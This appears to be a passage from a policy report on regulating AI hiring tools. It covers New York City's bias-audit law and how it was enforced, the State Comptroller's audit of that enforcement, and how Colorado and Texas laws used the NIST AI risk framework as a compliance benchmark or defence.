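Auditors applied even a simple formula inconsistently. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 54 per cent of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. A standards committee would probably have found this ambiguity during a public enquiry, though DCWP also held two rounds of public comment on its rules.

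### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the review's methods in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, a consultancy that sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read policies and complaint records, made test calls, and repeated a compliance review that DCWP had done.

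According to DLA Piper, 75 per cent of the test calls to 311, the city's complaint hotline, never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The department had received very few complaints and had not tried to find out why. Applicants are unlikely to complain if they do not know that software ranked them, and others may have given up after calling 311.

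DCWP's compliance review covered 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality, auditor independence and how employers had posted the results. DCWP had made little use of the city's technology office, which could have helped it assess the tools.

DCWP took the names of the 32 companies from publications by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union that had identified employers with published audits. It therefore reviewed employers that had made some attempt to comply, and not those that had posted nothing. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

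DCWP responded that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak, since the department had barely looked for any. DCWP accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, help from the technology office, and closer checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

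The rules do not seem to have changed in 2026. In late August, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the department's page on the law, still referred employers to the existing rule and mentioned no amendment. The same month, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described tighter enforcement as dependent on DCWP carrying out the recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

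Enforcement could still become stricter under the old rules. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that DCWP had more money and staff and had become more aggressive in general under Sam Levine, who had been commissioner for ten months. If the department takes this approach to hiring tools, it could start by asking employers that have posted nothing how they decide whom to interview.

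### How the NIST framework gained legal weight

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, and NIST issues no certificate for following it. It divides AI risk management into four functions: governing the use of AI through policies and clear responsibilities, mapping the context and the people a system could affect, measuring the risks, and managing them according to priority.

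Each function contains more detailed outcomes, one of which is that the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the framework lets the organisation decide how much risk is acceptable, so it sets no maximum gap between groups. NIST also expects organisations to adapt the framework to their needs.

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, gave the voluntary NIST framework a legal role. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) calls the act the first comprehensive state law on AI. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination in employment, housing, lending and other important decisions. A deployer could demonstrate reasonable care by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with the NIST framework, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law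 Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains.

SB 24-205 also named ISO/IEC 42001 and allowed companies to use comparable frameworks. A certificate would have been useful but not conclusive evidence for an employer, because an ISO/IEC 42001 audit checks how an organisation manages AI, not whether its software treats applicants fairly. The law also contained an affirmative defence, which the accused company has to prove. It protected a company that discovered and corrected a violation and otherwise complied with a recognised framework.

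Texas followed in 2025 with HB 149, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect in January 2026. It names the "most recent version" of a companion document, NIST's profile for generative AI, so NIST can change the Texas benchmark by revising the profile, without a vote in the legislature. The profile is an odd choice for software that only ranks applicants, which may not be generative, but a company can rely on another nationally or internationally recognised framework instead.

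| | Colorado, SB 24-205 | Texas, HB 149 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on discrimination | Take reasonable care to avoid it | Do not develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully |
| Document named | NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST profile for generative AI |
| What the company must show | A risk programme consistent with the framework; for the defence, also that it found and corrected the violation | Substantial compliance with the framework, and that its internal review found the violation |
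| What it gains | Evidence of reasonable care, or a defence | No liability for the violation |
| Who judges | Attorney general decides whether to sue; a court decides disputes | The same |
| Position in December 2026 | Replaced before it took effect | In force |

Neither law lets a rejected applicant sue under it, and neither requires an independent body to confirm that a company follows the framework.

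### Why the Texas provision gives the framework little weight

Lawyers disagree about how complying with the NIST framework protects a company in Texas. Mondaq's *Texas Enacts Responsible AI Governance Act* lists substantial compliance as a protection in its own right. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats it as a condition for violations that a company discovers through its own risk review. The Act's wording supports the second reading. A defendant escapes liability if it "discovers a violation" in one of several ways, and compliance with a framework matters only if the discovery came from an internal review.

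A company that discovers the same violation through testing or a customer complaint has a defence without following any framework. It can also avoid a lawsuit without one if it corrects the violation, documents the correction and changes its policies within 60 days of a notice from the attorney general. The Act also presumes that every defendant used reasonable care unless someone proves otherwise.

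The rule on intent narrows the defence further. Unequal results alone do not prove a violation, so an employer that did not intend to discriminate has little need for the defence under this Act, even if its software has an impact ratio of 0.64. Employers that discriminate on purpose would rarely need an internal review to discover it. The defence is most useful to a large company whose compliance staff find that a manager set up the software to reject, for example, applicants over 50.

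The defence could spare that company a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 if a court considered the violation impossible to cure. But an applicant may have trouble starting the process. The Act tells the attorney general to set up a complaints page for consumers and ties the power to demand documents to complaints made there, and its definition of consumers excludes people acting in an employment context.

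### Colorado's provision did not survive

Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 "with reservations", warning of a complex compliance regime and a patchwork of state laws. The legislature later moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026. A federal lawsuit challenged the law, and according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the state's attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer while its replacement was pending.

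Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026). A working group convened by the governor had drafted the proposal, and the legislature adopted it almost unchanged. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It removes the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessment, the risk management programme and the affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. It leaves discrimination to existing law.

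With those provisions gone, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 no longer have the role Colorado had given them, and the benefit promised by the 2024 law never became available. A company can still follow either one, and its records may help if someone sues it for discrimination. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that companies still have transparency, disclosure and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

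### Whether a court could use such a framework

One objection to naming the NIST framework in a law is that its flexible advice gives a court little to measure an employer's conduct against. Suppose Colorado's original law had taken effect, and the attorney general had sued an employer whose hiring software had an impact ratio of 0.64. The employer could produce extensive records of its risk management, but the judge would find no threshold for the impact ratio in the framework, and no rule on how many of the suggested outcomes a careful employer has to pursue.

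The usual reply is that the law rewards documented care, which a court can examine without a numerical limit. A judge could ask whether the employer measured selection rates before anyone complained, who saw the result, and what they did about it. An employer that recorded 0.64 in March and changed nothing until it received a letter in November would struggle to show that it had been careful. It would have a much better case if it had tested three alternatives and explained why each was worse. American courts handle negligence claims similarly, using expert witnesses to explain what a careful company would have done.

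This is a good answer for a law like Colorado's, where the legal question was whether the company took reasonable care. A judge could reject a programme that followed only the easy parts of the framework. It is less convincing for Texas, where a company has to show that it "substantially complies" with a document that users are meant to adapt. If the company may choose which advice applies to it, a court needs a further test of whether it chose sensibly, and the Act does not provide one.

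An employer can document its care and get a bad result anyway, as can an organisation with a management certificate. A defence based on care then protects the employer from a penalty, but the applicants have still lost their interviews. This seems acceptable if the applicants can seek a remedy under discrimination law, as Colorado's lawmakers evidently assumed when they left the matter to that law.

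Rewarding care solves one problem that New York's law created. A New York employer that finds a low ratio must publish evidence that others can use against it, and it gets no legal credit for testing. A company that expects some credit has a reason to test honestly and keep the results. Connecticut's SB 5, which applies from October 2027, tries to offer that credit without naming a framework. It borrows from the New York law but replaces the audit with notices to applicants. According to Washington Legal Foundation, courts and the state's human rights commission may take anti-bias testing into account when they judge discrimination claims.

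Connecticut's solution drops the published ratio, which is the most useful part of the New York law for anyone outside the company. A better law could require employers to calculate the ratio by a fixed formula and file it in a central public register, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. An employer with a ratio below 0.8 would also have to file its explanation and any changes it had made. These filings would not settle whether the employer had discriminated, but they would give a court a ratio it could compare with other employers' ratios and a record of how the employer responded.
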